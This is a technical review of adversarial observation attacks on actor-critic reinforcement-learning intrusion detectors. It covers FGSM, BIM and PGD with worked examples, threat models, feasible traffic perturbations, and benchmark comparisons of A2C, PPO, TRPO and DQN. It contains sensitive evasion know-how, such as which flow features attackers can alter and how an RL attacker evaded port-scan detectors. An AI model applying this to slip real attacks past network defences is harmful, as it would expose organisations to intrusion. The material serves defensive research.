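# Hardening actor-critic threat detectors against manipulated observations: adversarial training, certified robustness and ensembles

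## Actor-critic threat detectors and attacks on what they observe

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when the traffic shows signs of an attack. Older systems compare traffic with a database of known attack patterns. Newer ones learn from examples, and some of those use reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning with neural networks to security problems. Fifteen dealt with intrusion detection and seven with agents that defend a whole network on their own.

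An actor-critic agent contains two neural networks. The actor turns what the agent sees into probabilities over its possible actions, such as labelling a connection "benign" or "malicious". The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. Both share a weakness of neural networks in general, which is that a small, well-chosen change to the input can produce a large change in the output. Someone who can shape the traffic or the alerts that reach the agent can exploit this to make an attack pass as harmless. Such a change, made while the agent is in use, is an observation attack. (Tampering with the training data is a separate problem.)

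### How the actor and the critic learn

The agent receives an observation, a vector of numbers that describes part of the network's true state. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built and attacked a detector whose observation consists of 76 features of one connection, including its duration and the number of packets in each direction, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. An observation attack alters this vector without changing the network's state.

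The action, in a detector, is the label. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, used the simplest possible reward: +1 when the label is correct and −1 when it is wrong. A missed attack then costs exactly as much as a false alarm, which few network operators would agree with, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of present and future rewards:

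Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future rewards. Only the current label matters when γ = 0, while a reward 27 steps away keeps about three quarters of its weight when γ = 0.99.

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a simple algorithm for training the pair. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it in a version that runs many copies of the agent out of step with one another; A2C runs the copies in step. After k actions the algorithm compares what the agent earned with what the critic had predicted. The difference estimates the advantage of the action taken:

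Aₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(xₜ₊ₖ) − V(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at step t and V(x) is the critic's estimate of the return from x onwards. Writing π(a | x) for the probability that the actor gives to action a, the actor's parameters θ move in the direction

Aₜ · ∇θ log π(aₜ | xₜ)

so that an action which turned out better than predicted becomes more probable, and one which turned out worse becomes less so. The critic learns by regression. It reduces the squared error (Gₜ − V(xₜ))², where Gₜ stands for everything in the advantage formula except the final −V(xₜ).

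Suppose, ignoring later connections, that the actor gives the label "malicious" a probability of 0.7 for a malicious connection, and the critic has learned the matching expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the actor draws "malicious", it receives a reward of +1 and the advantage is 0.6. If it draws "benign", it receives −1 and the advantage is −1.4. Both outcomes raise the probability of "malicious" for similar traffic, the first by reinforcing the right label and the second by discouraging the wrong one.

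Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) are related to A2C and limit the size of each update. PPO (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*) clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that the actor gains nothing by moving further in one update. TRPO (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015, *Trust Region Policy Optimization*) caps the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new action probabilities have drifted from the old ones. These limits keep training stable, but they do not restrict how much the actor's output changes when somebody alters the observation.

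### Flow detectors and network defence agents

Reinforcement learning assumes that actions have consequences. For one of the two kinds of agent here, they mostly do not.

A flow detector labels one network connection (a flow) at a time. Merzouk trained A2C, PPO and TRPO detectors of this kind, along with two value-based ones, which have no separate actor and pick the action with the highest estimated return. The training data are tables in which each row summarises a whole connection. The agent labels a row, collects its reward and receives another row, drawn in random order whatever the label was. The expected return of giving label a to observation x is therefore

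Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ · E[V(x′)]

where x′ is the next observation and E denotes the average over what it might be. The second term is the same for both labels, so it cancels when the agent compares them. A high γ adds nothing except noise from the rewards of unrelated connections. Zhang and colleagues, whose detector is value-based, set γ to 0.001, which all but removes the future from the problem.

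Researchers disagree about whether this still counts as reinforcement learning. Merzouk argues that rows describing whole connections satisfy the Markov property, which requires that the next state depend only on the current one, while individual packets from the same connection do not. McFadden and colleagues consider it a modelling error to chain independent samples, because the agent can learn links between unrelated connections. They recommend contextual bandits, which receive an observation, make one choice and collect one reward, with no sequence. Merzouk seems right on the formal point, since independent rows satisfy the property trivially, but the practical objection still holds. A trained flow detector is therefore a classifier at run time, so the large literature on attacking and defending classifiers applies to it with little adaptation.

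A network defence agent takes a series of actions, such as isolating or restoring machines, and each one changes what it observes next. MiniCAGE, a simulator McFadden and colleagues used in some of their experiments, has 13 machines in three subnets: one for users, one for the enterprise's own systems, and an operational one that holds a critical server. The agent must keep an intruder away from that server. If a manipulated observation causes the agent to leave an infected machine alone, the intruder still controls it at the next step and can move from there to other machines. Every later observation then comes from a network in worse condition, and correct decisions afterwards may not undo the damage. The discount factor γ has to be high in this setting, because otherwise losing the server thirty steps later would have too little effect on the agent's choices.

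One MiniCAGE result shows how much a small mismatch between training and testing can lower an agent's score over an episode, although it involved no manipulated observations. Agents trained to move before the intruder in each turn scored −17.2 on average when tested in that order, where the best possible score is zero. When the intruder moved first, the same agents scored −72.7.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that an observation attack leaves the true state unchanged, so it affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. This holds for an agent that reads only its latest observation. But defence agents often need some memory, because the current alerts may not show an intruder's stolen passwords or hidden footholds, and an agent with memory can carry a false reading into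 later decisions.

The two kinds of agent also need different yardsticks. For a flow detector, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious cases that the detector labels benign, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that it labels malicious:

FNR = missed attacks / all attacks

FPR = false alarms / all benign cases

Accuracy alone can hide a detector's failure to catch malicious traffic. In the test set of Zhang and colleagues, 62% of the connections are benign, so a detector that labelled everything benign would be 62% accurate with an FNR of 100%. An attacker who disguises malicious traffic is trying to raise the FNR. If the attacker leaves benign connections unchanged, the FPR of a fixed detector stays the same, but the defence may raise it. For a defence agent, the natural measure is the return over a whole episode, with and without the attack.

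### What the critic is good for, once training is over

A deployed agent uses only its actor to choose actions, so an attacker gains nothing by fooling the critic. But during training, if the critic misestimates the value of an observation, the actor is updated with a wrong advantage estimate and learns the wrong behavior.

The critic can still help an attacker who has obtained a copy, first by helping them time the attack. Changing an observation when every action is equally good wastes effort and risks discovery. Merzouk's review of earlier research, nearly all of it on Atari games, describes one comparison in which the value function indicated the best step for injecting a perturbation. It also describes a study in which strategically timed attacks cut the rewards of two agents, one of them an actor-critic, across five games.

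The second use is choosing a direction. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, computed the gradient of the critic's output with respect to its input and stepped against it:

x′ = x − ε · ∇ₓV(x) / ‖∇ₓV(x)‖

The result is an observation at distance ε from the original that the critic rates as worse. In tests on a PPO agent that drives a simulated car on a motorway, false observations computed this way did less harm than those computed from the actor, which were meant to make the agent's preferred action less probable. The critic-based method did more harm when the two methods were used to change the actual positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. This makes sense because a false observation does harm only through the action it provokes, which the actor's gradient targets directly, whereas the critic's gradient finds situations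 that are bad to be in, which matters when the situation is real.

That is a driving simulation, and attackers in security have a slightly different aim. Someone attacking a defence agent would more often want the network to look healthier than it is, so they would follow the critic's gradient upwards. The critic is of little use for attacking a flow detector. With γ near zero, it estimates only how likely the current label is to be right, and what follows a connection doesn't make it a better time to attack.

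### Budgets, norms and what the attacker knows

Without some limit on the change, every detector fails, since an attacker could replace the observation of an attack with that of an ordinary web request. The attack budget ε is the largest change under consideration. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change δ = x′ − x. Two norms dominate:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all features i

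L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An L∞ budget of 0.1, on features that run from 0 to 1, lets the attacker change every feature at once by up to a tenth of its range. An L2 budget of 0.1 is much stricter. With 76 features, the corners of the L∞ region lie at an L2 distance of 0.1 × √76, or about 0.87, from the original input. A robustness figure for "ε = 0.1" therefore means little unless the norm is also given, and Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of attacks on intrusion detectors for measuring different attacks in different norms. Merzouk tested L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.1. Neither norm accounts for the constraints on network traffic, so many vectors inside the budget describe traffic that no attacker could send.

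The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has none of these. Zhang and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who can still submit inputs and read the outputs. Merzouk's black-box attacker trains a substitute detector, attacks it, and relies on transfer, the tendency of attacks built on one model to work on another. A grey-box attacker may know the architecture or the training data but lacks the parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption for a real intruder, but evaluators use it because it comes closer to the worst case and because parameters do leak.

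### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one step. Let J(x, y) be the loss that is high when the actor gives label y a low probability: J(x, y) = −log π(y | x). The attacker takes the gradient of this loss with respect to the observation, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every feature by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

For a flow detector, y is the true label, "malicious". A defence agent has no true label at each time step, so the attacker can instead use the action the agent would have taken on the unmodified observation. A targeted version subtracts the step and replaces y with the desired label. With only two labels, the two versions are equivalent.

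The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the budget is an L∞ bound. If the loss were linear in the features, the attacker would raise it most by moving each feature as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss, however steep the slope. In practice the attacker also clips each feature to its valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes for pixel values.

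In this example, a linear actor observes three features of each flow: packets per second (x₁), average packet size (x₂) and duration (x₃). Using invented weights, it computes a score z = 2.0x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 1.0x₃ − 1.0. It gives "malicious" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so it labels a flow malicious whenever z is above zero. A malicious flow arrives with x = (0.60, 0.20, 0.50).

- **Before the attack.** z = 1.20 − 0.30 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.40. The probability of "malicious" is 0.60, and the detector raises an alarm.
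- **The gradient.** For y = "malicious", ∇ₓJ = −(1 − 0.60) × (2.0, −1.5, 1.0) = (−0.80, 0.60, −0.40). Its signs are (−, +, −).
- **The step with ε = 0.05.** x′ = (0.55, 0.25, 0.45) and z = 0.175. The probability is 0.54 and the alarm still sounds.
- **The step with ε = 0.10.** x′ = (0.50, 0.30, 0.40), so z = 1.00 − 0.45 + 0.40 − 1.00 = −0.05. The probability falls to 0.49 and the detector labels the flow benign.

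The score drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 4.5ε, so the label flips once ε passes 0.40/4.5, about 0.089. Under an L2 budget of 0.10, the score could fall by at most 0.27, so the label would not change. If the detector sampled its label from the actor's probabilities instead of choosing the more likely one, the attack that flips the label would only raise the chance of a miss from 40% to 51%.

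An attack on only three features is weak. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and pointed out that it shifts a linear score by ε times the number of features times the average size of a weight, so the shift grows with the number of features even if the budget stays the same. With 76 features and an average weight size of 0.5, a budget of 0.05 moves the score by 1.9, enough to lower a flow's predicted probability of being malicious from 80% to 37%. FGSM is exact for a linear model of this kind, so no other point within the L∞ budget does more damage. They tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

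Most actors are not linear, and the gradient at the starting point may mislead once the observation has moved. The basic iterative method (BIM), which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) traces to work by Kurakin and colleagues in 2016, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Starting from δ₀ = 0,

δₙ₊₁ = clip(δₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x + δₙ, y)), −ε, ε)

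where the clipping cuts any component that has grown beyond ε back to ε. On the linear actor above, BIM with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.10 walks to the same corner as FGSM in five steps and stays there. On a curved loss surface it can find points that FGSM misses, at the price of one gradient computation per step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop in a more general form:

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

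The projection Π returns the nearest point within the budget. For L∞, this is the same clipping that BIM uses, and PGD differs only in that it usually starts from a random point inside the budget, often running from several such points and keeping the best result. For L2, the attacker steps along the gradient divided by its length instead of using the gradient's signs, and Π scales δ back to length ε whenever δ is longer than that. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the worst observation for a nonlinear actor, so a detector that withstands FGSM may fail against PGD, and one that withstands PGD may fail against another attack.

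### Three families of defence

Adversarial training attacks the agent's observations while it learns, so that the actor learns to decide correctly on manipulated input. Certification aims to prove that no change within a stated budget can alter a decision or push a return below a stated bound. One widely used method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the observation and takes the most frequent answer. Ensembles combine several detectors, by majority vote or a weighted average, so that a change that fools one might not fool the rest. The obvious risk is that attacks transfer between models.

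## Deciding which observations an attacker can change

Every defence protects against only some manipulated observations. A threat model identifies which ones matter by specifying what the attacker wants, what they know about the detector, what feedback they get, and which features they can change and by how much. Writing the threat model before choosing a defence helps avoid adopting an attack budget just because the favoured defence handles it well.

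Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) provide a usable template in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They ask how much power the attacker has over the training data, the feature set, the trained model, the detector's output, and the depth of manipulation, meaning whether the attacker alters real traffic or the feature vector itself. They assume the attacker already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay hidden.

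They consider partial knowledge of the features realistic, since an expert can guess that a detector looks at durations and byte counts. Reading the model or the training data usually requires breaking into some of the organisation's best-protected machines. Feedback is also harder to get than many studies assume. Alerts go to an administrator's console, so the attacker learns the detector's decision only in special cases, such as when the system blocks traffic automatically or when the attacker can buy the same commercial product and test against it. The most realistic attacker in this scheme alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and cannot change the training data.

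A threat model can assume that the attacker knows a lot about the detector, while strictly limiting the attacker to changes that are possible in real traffic. For example, an attacker with a leaked copy of the model can see how the detector decides, but still can't send a packet of negative length.

### Modifiable, recalculated and fixed features

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 76 features of their value-based flow detector into three groups. Five are modifiable: the packet count and total bytes in each direction, and the duration. An attacker can change these by padding, splitting or injecting packets, or by altering the timing. Another eight are calculated from those five and must be updated whenever they change. The remaining 63 stay fixed.

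A hypothetical flow has F = 20 forward packets (those from the side that opened the connection), carrying L_F = 2,000 bytes, and B = 40 backward packets, carrying L_B = 40,000 bytes. It lasts D = 2,000,000 microseconds, or two seconds. The attacker adds pauses between packets until the flow lasts four seconds.

| Recalculated feature | Formula | Original flow | Duration doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
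| Forward packets per second | 10⁶ · F / D | 10 | 5 |
| Backward packets per second | 10⁶ · B / D | 20 | 10 |
| All packets per second | sum of the two rates above | 30 | 15 |
| Bytes per second | 10⁶ · (L_F + L_B) / D | 21,000 | 10,500 |
| Average packet size | (L_F + L_B) / (F + B) | 700 | 700 |
| Average forward size | L_F / F | 100 | 100 |
| Average backward size | L_B / B | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Download/upload ratio | whole part of B / F | 2 | 2 |

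FGSM and its relatives ignore these formulas, so they easily produce vectors that no connection could have:

- The duration rises to four seconds while the packet rate stays at 30 per second. That requires 120 packets, and the flow has 60.
- The forward rate rises to 12 and the backward rate to 22, while the total rate falls to 28.
- The number of forward packets becomes 20.5.

The grouping overstates how much control an intruder has over backward packets. These packets come from the other end of the connection, so an intruder who contacts somebody else's server has only limited influence over them. A botnet operator who runs both ends has more. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) instead groups features by who controls them. The attacker directly controls the packets and bytes they send, the duration and some flag counts.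 They can also influence statistics over many flows by repeating a behaviour. The remote host or the network determines the rest.

The grouping is also incomplete because the eight recalculated features do not include the mean gap between packets. This mean equals the duration divided by the number of gaps, so doubling the duration of the example flow raises it from about 34 to 68 milliseconds. A detector that uses it would therefore receive a contradictory observation even from an attack that follows every formula in the table. Li, working with language models that label flows, finds such dependent features automatically by changing the controllable ones and recording which others change. When Li's detectors used only features that the attacker could not change even indirectly, none of the 180 attack attempts altered their input, but accuracy on clean traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points.

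The constraints cost attackers a good deal too. Zhang and colleagues found that they removed more than half of BIM's effect, although a single perturbation added to every flow could still get about 90% of attacks past the detector. Part of BIM's loss may come from the way the attack handles the constraints. It masks the gradient so that only the five modifiable features move, and recalculates the other eight afterwards. A better attack would anticipate their effect on the loss J. For duration, it would follow

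dJ/dD = ∂J/∂D + Σⱼ (∂J/∂rⱼ) · (drⱼ/dD)

where the rⱼ are the recalculated features. A detector that survives the masked attack has not necessarily survived this one.

### What ε means after rescaling

Min-max scaling replaces each feature x with (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are that feature's smallest and largest values in the data. A budget of ε on the scaled feature therefore allows a change of up to ε · (max − min) in the original units, so the allowed change differs between features.

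Suppose durations in the data run from 0 to 120 seconds and forward packet counts from 0 to 5,000. With ε = 0.04, the largest budget Zhang and colleagues tested, the attacker can change the duration by up to 4.8 seconds and the packet count by up to 200. The attacker could therefore increase the example flow from 2 to 6.8 seconds and from 20 to 220 forward packets. For a flow of 100 seconds and 4,000 packets, the same budget would change each value by at most 5%. Zhang and colleagues chose their range of ε to keep perturbations imperceptible in the scaled data, but the example flow would have eleven times as many packets, which would be obvious to anyone reading a traffic log.

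The range also depends on outliers. If the data contained one connection with 50,000 forward packets, ε = 0.04 would allow 2,000 extra packets instead of 200, even though the attacker would be the same.

The same budget can also be far too small. A scanning probe and its reply, two packets one microsecond apart, have a rate of 2,000,000 packets per second. Suppose this is the highest rate in the data, so its scaled value is 1. If the second packet arrives a millisecond later, the scaled duration changes by less than 0.00001, but the packet rate drops to about 2,000 per second and its scaled value to 0.001. An L∞ budget of 0.04 excludes this observation, even though the attacker only has to delay one packet by a millisecond. Li notes more generally that the budget limits the features the attacker changes directly, and that the recalculated ones can exceed it. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Robustness-driven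 Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the three feature groups but switches to an L2 budget.

Limits are clearer when they are set separately for each modifiable feature, in its original units, and allowed to differ for increases and decreases, because attackers can usually add delay, packets or padding more easily than they can remove anything. How much they can add depends on the attack. A password-guessing tool can wait ten seconds between attempts, but a traffic flood has to stay fast to overwhelm its target.

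A threat model for the example flow might be as follows, with invented limits. The attacker wants a malicious connection labelled benign, has a leaked copy of the model and cannot alter the training data. They can add up to 10 seconds of delay, 50 forward packets and 20,000 forward bytes, but cannot remove anything. Rates, averages and gaps change accordingly, all other features stay the same, and the attack must still work.

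### Four tests of validity

Merzouk proposes four criteria that a manipulated observation must meet to describe real traffic. Each value must lie within its feature's range. Binary features must be 0 or 1. A feature with several categories, such as the protocol, must take exactly one value. Finally, the features must be compatible with each other, which rules out a connection that uses the SSH remote-login service over UDP.

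He ran seven attacks against supervised neural networks, not reinforcement learning agents, on three public datasets. The attacks were FGSM; BIM; DeepFool, which moves an input toward the nearest decision boundary; three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a small change, measured in a chosen norm, that fools the model; and JSMA, which alters only the most influential features. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that broke each of the first three criteria, in the order NSL-KDD / UNSW-NB15 / CIDDS-001.

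| Attack | Value out of range | Binary feature not 0 or 1 | More than one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, DeepFool | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| C&W, L2 | over 99 on all three | over 99 on all three | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| C&W, L∞ | 74 / 93 / 99 | 75 / 93 / 99.8 | 28 / 49 / 0.2 |
| C&W, L0 (fewest features) | 70 / 33 / 0.4 | 58 / 15 / 99.7 | 0.2 / 0.02 / 0.5 |
| JSMA | 0.01 / 7 / 0 | 32 / 68 / 0.7 | 31 / 68 / 0.7 |

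Some of the results are impossible. One FGSM example had a connection lasting −22 seconds. A C&W example set a packet's time-to-live to 474, but that field has eight bits and cannot exceed 255.

The first column probably overstates the problem. Merzouk switched off clipping in all seven attacks to compare them on equal terms, and clipping would have brought every out-of-range value back within the limits. He also took the limits from the smallest and largest values in the test data, so some of the values he counted as out of range may be merely unusual. Clipping does not help with the other two columns, because a binary feature that moves from 0 to 0.1 is still between 0 and 1.

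JSMA does comparatively well because it changes only about two features per example. An example that passes these tests may still be infeasible, because Merzouk did not count violations of the fourth criterion, since nobody had written down all the relations between the features. He suggests looking for these relations in the correlations between features. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but traffic does not have to obey a correlation. His tests of A2C, PPO and TRPO detectors also allowed changes to every feature, so the failure rates mostly reflect how the models respond to impossible observations.

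### Does impossible traffic matter?

Even a consistent feature vector may not correspond to any real traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes finding packets that produce a given vector as the main obstacle to using gradient attacks on real networks. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of duration. To increase it in real traffic, rather than just editing a number in the feature vector, the attacker has to rewrite the malware so that it pauses, and the software that extracts features then has to compute the intended duration. The pauses may also change features that the attacker wanted to leave alone. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) explains that success rates measured on feature vectors systematically overestimate those achievable with real traffic because of these side effects and the need to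 keep the attack working.

A budget can be useful even if most of the vectors within it don't correspond to real traffic. If a detector gives the right answer for every vector within the budget, it also does so for the few that do correspond to real traffic, and nobody has to write down the rules of network protocols. This reasoning holds only if the budget contains everything the attacker can do, and the delayed probe shows that it may not. The detector must also be right everywhere within the budget, which adversarial training does not guarantee.

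Experiments with supervised detectors gave mixed results. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that training a botnet detector on unconstrained PGD examples, none of them valid traffic, stopped every feasible attack they tried. The same method barely helped a malware detector, raising its accuracy against functioning modified malware from 76.3% to 76.8%, while training on such malware raised it to 95.2%. The feasible and infeasible changes pointed in similar directions for botnets but in quite different directions for malware.

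The opposing worry is that training against unconstrained attacks makes a detector robust to traffic that cannot exist. Labelling an impossible vector malicious causes no false alarms by itself, because no benign connection will ever produce it. But a network of limited size may fit real traffic less well if it also has to fit many impossible vectors. A more concrete problem is that the budget around a malicious flow may contain ordinary flows that differ from it in a feature the attacker cannot change. A detector that flags everything within the budget will flag those ordinary flows too, even though the attacker could never make the malicious flow match them.

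Feasible attacks are clearly better for estimating risk, and results from unconstrained attacks need to be labelled as such. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat their unconstrained results as weaknesses of the model, not as evidence that every perturbation is realisable traffic. For defence, a larger set of perturbations is acceptable if it contains all the feasible ones and the false alarms remain tolerable.

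### What seeing the features is worth to an attacker

In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) avoided the feasibility problem by sending real packets. They installed three supervised detectors on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and trained a reinforcement learning attacker to scan its ports undetected. For each probe, the attacker chose a delay, a payload size and a combination of TCP flags, the markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection. It then received feedback on whether the detector had labelled the probe normal.

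The attacker saw none of the detector's 154 features, the 20 most important, or all of them. It never saw the model's parameters. The detectors caught between 91% and 99.8% of an ordinary scan, but the trained attacker evaded them most of the time. These are its evasion rates over the last 50 of 500 training episodes, averaged over three runs:

| Detector | No features | Top 20 | All 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
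| XGBoost (decision trees) | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional network | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Fully connected network | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

Seeing more features did not reliably help the attacker, and against XGBoost it seems to have hurt. The best possible attack with all 154 features is still at least as good as the best one with none, because an attacker can always ignore what it sees. The drop reflects how well this attacker learned in 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show that revealing features is harmless. The 61.9% is also an average over runs that ranged from 38% to 84%. Hiding the features evidently offers little protection when the attacker can see the verdicts. A much simpler learner that ignored the features evaded each of the three detectors more than 97% of the time, in one run per detector. But Apruzzese and colleagues consider verdicts difficult to obtain.

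Some of the probes that evaded the detector were also useless to the attacker. A normal scan sends SYN packets, which get a different reply from an open port than from a closed one. Against XGBoost, the attacker with more features came to favour SYN-ACK packets. In the logs that North and colleagues examined, all 5,940 of these drew the same reply whether the port was open or closed, so the attacker evaded the detector without learning which ports were open. Sending real packets guarantees that the traffic can exist, but the evaluator still has to check that the attack achieves its purpose.

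### When the observation comes from behaviour

The port-scan detectors computed some features over windows of 3 to 60 seconds, so each probe also altered the features computed for later ones. Intruders usually influence a network defence agent's observations in this way, through their actions on the network, rather than editing them directly. For example, they might scan slowly, log in with a stolen password instead of exploiting a flaw, or set off alerts on one machine to draw attention away from another.

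A norm ball is a poor description of which observations an attacker can change. Suppose an agent observes one alert bit, 0 or 1, for each of 13 machines. With an L∞ budget below 1, the attacker cannot flip any bits, and with a budget of 1 they can produce any of the 8,192 possible observations. Limiting the number of flipped bits is a little better, but it treats all machines alike. An intruder who controls one office computer can easily cause alerts on its neighbours and perhaps none on an isolated server. The number of flipped bits also doesn't measure effort, since one scan may flip five bits while suppressing a single alert may require administrator rights.

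The threat model for such an agent should therefore list the actions an intruder can take from each position, the access each action requires, the alerts it may trigger and how long it takes. The defense should cover the observations that some sequence of these actions can produce, which is why evaluators use opponents that act inside a simulated network. Most of the actions also change the network's true state, so they are not pure observation attacks, and the agent's best response may change too. A numerical budget makes more sense if the intruder has taken over a sensor or the software that forwards alerts, because they can then falsify readings without touching anything else. In that case, the threat model has to specify which sensors they control and what values those sensors can report.

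## Measuring how an unprotected detector fails

Before hardening a detector, a defender needs to know how often the unprotected version misses attacks under the same budget that the defence will later face. *Adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning-based intrusion detection* (Merzouk, Neal and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison that includes actor-critic detectors. It is the full study of the A2C, PPO and TRPO detectors mentioned earlier.

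They compared these three with two value-based algorithms: the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each label, and QRDQN, a variant that estimates the whole distribution of returns. For each algorithm they tried 16 network sizes, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 hidden layers of 32, 64, 128 or 256 units. Five algorithms and three datasets make 240 configurations. They trained each one 70 times, which produced 16,800 detectors, all of them flow detectors or their equivalent. They then ran FGSM and BIM on the malicious test records. The attacks had full access to the model and could change every feature, with L∞ budgets up to 0.1.

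UNSW-NB15 contains simulated modern traffic with nine kinds of attack, and NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a dataset from 1999. CICIoV2024 instead records messages between the electronic components of a 2019 Ford.

### Similar on clean traffic, far apart under attack

Merzouk and colleagues measured clean performance with the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

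TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. On UNSW-NB15 most configurations scored between 0.93 and 0.95, and on NSL-KDD most scored around 0.8. PPO was the exception, because with larger networks its training became unstable and its scores varied widely from run to run.

The detectors differed far more under attack than on clean traffic. On UNSW-NB15, under FGSM at ε = 0.1, A2C with two layers of 256 units had an FNR of 7%, while DQN with a single layer had an FNR of 99%, whatever the width. These two had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.95 on clean traffic, so clean performance alone would not have shown which was more vulnerable.

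The table gives the lowest and highest FNR among the 16 network sizes at ε = 0.1, each averaged over 70 runs.

| Algorithm | UNSW-NB15, FGSM | UNSW-NB15, BIM | NSL-KDD, FGSM | NSL-KDD, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 7–57% | 7–71% | 38–71% | 38–75% |
| TRPO | 10–87% | 10–90% | 56–79% | 57–84% |
| PPO | 40–99% | 75–99% | 54–99% | 66–99% |
| DQN | 48–99% | 80–99% | 54–99% | 58–99% |
| QRDQN | 62–99% | 60–99% | 60–99% | 62–99% |

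A2C looks best, with TRPO second. Under FGSM, averaged over all sizes, A2C missed 27% of attacks on UNSW-NB15 and 54% on NSL-KDD, while TRPO missed 31% and 67%. The other three missed between 77% and 90% on average. Having an actor and a critic doesn't explain the difference, since PPO has both and did about as badly as DQN.

On CICIoV2024, A2C was instead the worst of the five, with an average FNR of about 80% at ε = 0.1, while DQN, QRDQN and PPO reached 50% to 60% and TRPO 37%. Nearly all of these detectors had labelled the clean data perfectly. This car dataset is an odd test, because every feature is a single bit and a change of at most 0.1 always yields a message that cannot exist. The result is therefore weak evidence about the danger to cars, but it shows that A2C's advantage on the other two datasets is not inherent to the algorithm.

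Network size mattered as much as the algorithm, but its effect varied by dataset. On UNSW-NB15, wider A2C networks did better under FGSM. A single layer of 32 units missed 57% of attacks, while a single layer of 256 missed 10%. On NSL-KDD, the smallest A2C network was the most robust, missing 38% of attacks, and the eight-layer networks missed 61% to 71%. On the car data, the largest networks did best for every algorithm. Merzouk and colleagues explain the first two patterns by saying that small A2C networks were too simple for UNSW-NB15 and large ones memorised NSL-KDD, and that both problems make a detector easier to fool.

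That explanation fits A2C reasonably well, but the TRPO results show that it gives a defender little guidance. TRPO's F1 score on the clean UNSW-NB15 test set was 0.95 for all 16 network sizes, but its FNR under FGSM ranged from 10% with one layer of 256 units to 87% with eight. Test scores would not have helped a team tell a fairly robust detector from one that was nearly useless under attack.

The budget can also change which detector ranks higher. For DQN, QRDQN and PPO, shallow networks withstood small changes better than deep ones, but their FNR rose sharply once ε passed about 0.03 to 0.04 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.05 to 0.06 on NSL-KDD. (The study's text gives these values ten times too large, which must be a slip, because the tests stopped at 0.1.) The shallow network would therefore do better in a test at ε = 0.02, and the deep one at 0.1.

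No algorithm in this study is inherently robust. Each miss rate applies only to one combination of algorithm, network size, dataset and attack method, and it is an average over several runs. DQN with four layers of 64 units missed 63% of attacks under FGSM on UNSW-NB15, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between runs. Because an organisation deploys a single trained detector, it has to test that detector rather than rely on the average.

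### Robust, or just hard to attack with gradients?

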